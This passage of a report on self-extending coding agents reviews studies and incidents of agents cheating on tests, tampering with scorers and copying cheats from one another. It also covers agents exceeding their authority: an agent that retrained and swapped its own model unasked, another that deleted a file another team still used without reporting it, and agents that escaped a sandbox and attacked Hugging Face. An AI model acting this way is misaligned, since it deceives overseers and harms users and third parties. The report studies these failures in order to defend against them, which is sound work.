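The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding the code was not enough, because the detector relied on records that the agent's own code produced. A fixed core that recorded every command itself would have given the detector evidence that the agent could not alter.

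EURISKO depended on its user, and Ren and colleagues conclude from this that self-improving agents need robust internal evaluation. Such evaluation would spare the user the work, but it should still be outside the code that the agent can edit.

### What the successors changed

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each edit responds to a single failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine, by Liu and colleagues, can also compare one agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. This helps it tell a general weakness from bad luck on one problem. With both systems limited to 200 task attempts and 24 edits, it beat its immediate predecessor, HGM, by 15 percentage points on 60 Polyglot tasks and by five points, or three tasks, on 60 SWE-bench tasks.

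The agents never see the private tests or their results during the search, and they have no network access. Liu and colleagues still warn that a bad edit can persist in an agent's descendants. A cheat could persist the same way, and would tend to spread if it raised the score.

According to alphasignalai's *When AI agents learn to engineer themselves*, agents in Meta's Hyperagents system can also rewrite the procedure they use to evaluate and improve themselves. This is meant to help them improve at work other than coding, but it also lets them change more of the checking.

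### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written description, to measure how often agents cheat. They told agents to follow the description, so any agent that passed must have cheated. They made one version of the tasks by changing a single expected answer and another by adding a test that contradicted an existing one.

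GPT-5, one of the strongest models of its time, cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of short contest problems with one changed answer. Larger projects probably offer more opportunities to cheat, and honest solutions to them are harder to find.

These rates do not apply to ordinary tasks, which an agent can usually solve honestly. But a self-extending program will sometimes create impossible tasks by accident. For example, if the user wants three shares that add up to 100.00 and a machine-written test requires each share to be 33.33, no program can satisfy both. Models often get the expected outputs wrong when they write tests, so such conflicts may be fairly common.

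The simplest remedy was to let the agent stop and report a problem with the task. This cut GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and that of another OpenAI model, o3, from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. If one new function in twenty came with a contradictory test, then at GPT-5's rates, 2.7% of all new functions would pass by cheating without this option, and about 0.5% with it.

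Instructions also reduced cheating, but less so on the larger tasks. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92% to 1% depending on the wording of the prompt. On the larger tasks, a stricter prompt lowered it only from 66% to 54%.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a similar limit with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Threatening the models with failure and listing what they must not do reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when instructed not to. Without such instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but honestly solved only 26.1%.

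Allowing repeated attempts can also increase cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after a failure, the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%. SelfEvolve's six rounds may involve the same trade-off.

Another model checking for cheating caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on the larger ones. A reviewing agent therefore helps but is not a sufficient safeguard, at least with models of that generation.

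### How much current models differ

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched a newer comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, technically reaching a goal while defeating its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

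| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
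| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The average can also hide a concentrated problem, as StrongDM's satisfaction score can. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%.

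Even if an agent rarely cheats, the risk of at least one cheat grows with the number of changes. An agent that cheated on 0.8% of changes, independently each time, would have a 33% chance of cheating at least once in 50 changes. At 4.1%, the chance would be 88%. The true rates on everyday requests are probably lower, since Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating is possible and tempting. Even so, a program that extends itself for years probably needs defences beyond a well-behaved model.

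### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in a self-extending program build on each other's work, and they may also copy each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

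Seeing that a cheat had been rejected did little to stop agents from cheating. Most copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected one. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, 70% of the agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

A validator that catches a cheat should also keep later agents from seeing it. Vaid found that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. SelfEvolve sends its generator an explanation of why the code failed, and EvoX Genesis lets agents record lessons from rejected changes. Both are useful for honest mistakes, but after a cheat it would be safer to start a fresh agent with the original request and leave the rejected code out of any shared memory.

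### An agent that replaced its own model

An agent can also exceed its task while trying to do what the user asked. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an application that translated plain requests into a made-up query language. The application and the coding agent that maintained it both ran on the same open-weights model, whose weights anyone can download and change.

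The application got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent concluded that the model was at fault, retrained it and put the new version into service, though nobody had asked it to train or replace anything. The application and all future copies of the agent then ran on the new model.

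Retraining is an ordinary way to teach a model a new language, so this was not cheating. But the change affected much more than the repair required. In further experiments, a model that an agent had retrained could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. Retraining also removed a refusal that the model had learned. Each of these changes affected every service that used the model.

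Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's own code. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole replacement.

Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether an agent may change the model at all. It also recommends requiring separate evaluation and approval of any new model before it goes into service, because nobody can predict everything that retraining will change. A company could easily grant both permission to train and permission to deploy without noticing what they allow together, since each may be reasonable on its own.

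The second control is especially important where the generator and the validator share a model, as in SelfEvolve. If an agent replaced that model, it would also replace the model that checks its later work. Other agents running on the new model could not provide an independent check.

### Harm that emerges as agents change themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) named this wider problem misevolution, meaning unintended harm that emerges as an agent improves itself. The paper examines changes in the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the order in which agents do their work). It found weaker safety behaviour, reward hacking during use, and agents that created insecure tools and then reused them. Agents built on leading models had these problems too.

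Insecure tools are the most obvious danger in a self-extending program. If later agents reused the expense recorder's unsafe search function for receipts, contacts and travel plans, the same flaw would exist in four places.

An agent's memory can cause harm even if its code doesn't change. If an agent notes that users accept its work faster when it leaves out warnings, it may gradually stop warning them. Each note could be accurate, and tests of new functions wouldn't check whether the agent still gives warnings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats misevolution as part of the risk from uncontrolled AI research, and examines agents that expand their own memories.

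*Your Agent May Misevolve* mostly tried extra instructions as remedies, which helped but fell well short of solving the problem. A validator that checks only the latest function cannot detect a gradual change, so a stronger remedy might be to rerun safety tests on the whole agent at intervals, as programmers rerun old tests after changing a program.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions outside the laboratory

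In the most serious recent case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark left their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Stokel-Walker reported in August, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that agents in a British safety evaluation had also taken unauthorized actions online. Both groups of agents were doing cybersecurity work, which involves breaking into systems, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often an agent writing a weather function would do anything similar. But the cases show that a sandbox can fail and that agents may pursue a score in ways that harm people who have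 nothing to do with the test.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from its own evaluations and other sources. In 25 of them, an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the collection would probably miss any agent that did erase the evidence.

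*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public user reports of more everyday problems. The most common complaint, in 43.4% of reports, was that an agent had done more than the user wanted. Destructive actions appeared in 17.2%, reward hacking in 6.0% and test tampering in 1.2%. About 79% of the incidents caused minor harm or none, while 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm.

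Nobody has verified these reports, and a language model sorted them. They also cannot show how often agents misbehave, because people seldom post about sessions that went well. The figure for test tampering may be low partly because users may never learn that an agent weakened a test, whereas they notice missing files at once.

### Are newer models better behaved?

Some evidence suggests that developers are reducing cheating. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. All of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

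In other tests, models did stray from the task or cheat. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity evaluations before its release. The model attempted attacks outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result describes what the model attempts rather than what users would experience. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

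These findings can all be true, because GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with Gray Swan's best score, is a later version than the one AISI tested, and the two tests measure different behaviour. A model may be honest about ordinary coding and still go too far in a simulated attack. Anyone who runs a self-extending program should therefore test a new model on that program's own tasks, including a few impossible ones, before switching models.

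### Keeping the checks out of reach

A better-established defence is to restrict agents' access to the checks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks, because agents use tests to work out what the code should do. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on ordinary tasks, but did not stop agents from writing code that passed the tests dishonestly.

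A program could combine the two approaches by showing the generator the examples the user has approved and keeping further tests in the fixed core, where the generator can't see them. StrongDM similarly keeps its scenarios outside the codebase. For the bill-splitter, the visible example might be 100.00 shared among three people, and the hidden tests could cover a thousand other bills. An agent that hard-coded the answer to the visible bill would fail almost all of them.

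The core also has to protect the evidence the checks use, including the logs, the list of tests and the model that acts as judge, because the agent that fooled the honesty detector never saw its code. The agent needs a way to report that a test is wrong, and the program should treat that as an acceptable outcome instead of another failed attempt.

None of this prevents an agent from reaching a good result by unacceptable means. A hidden test of Irregular's application would have checked only whether the translations were right, so an agent could have passed it by retraining the model. To stop that, the program has to limit what the agent may change.
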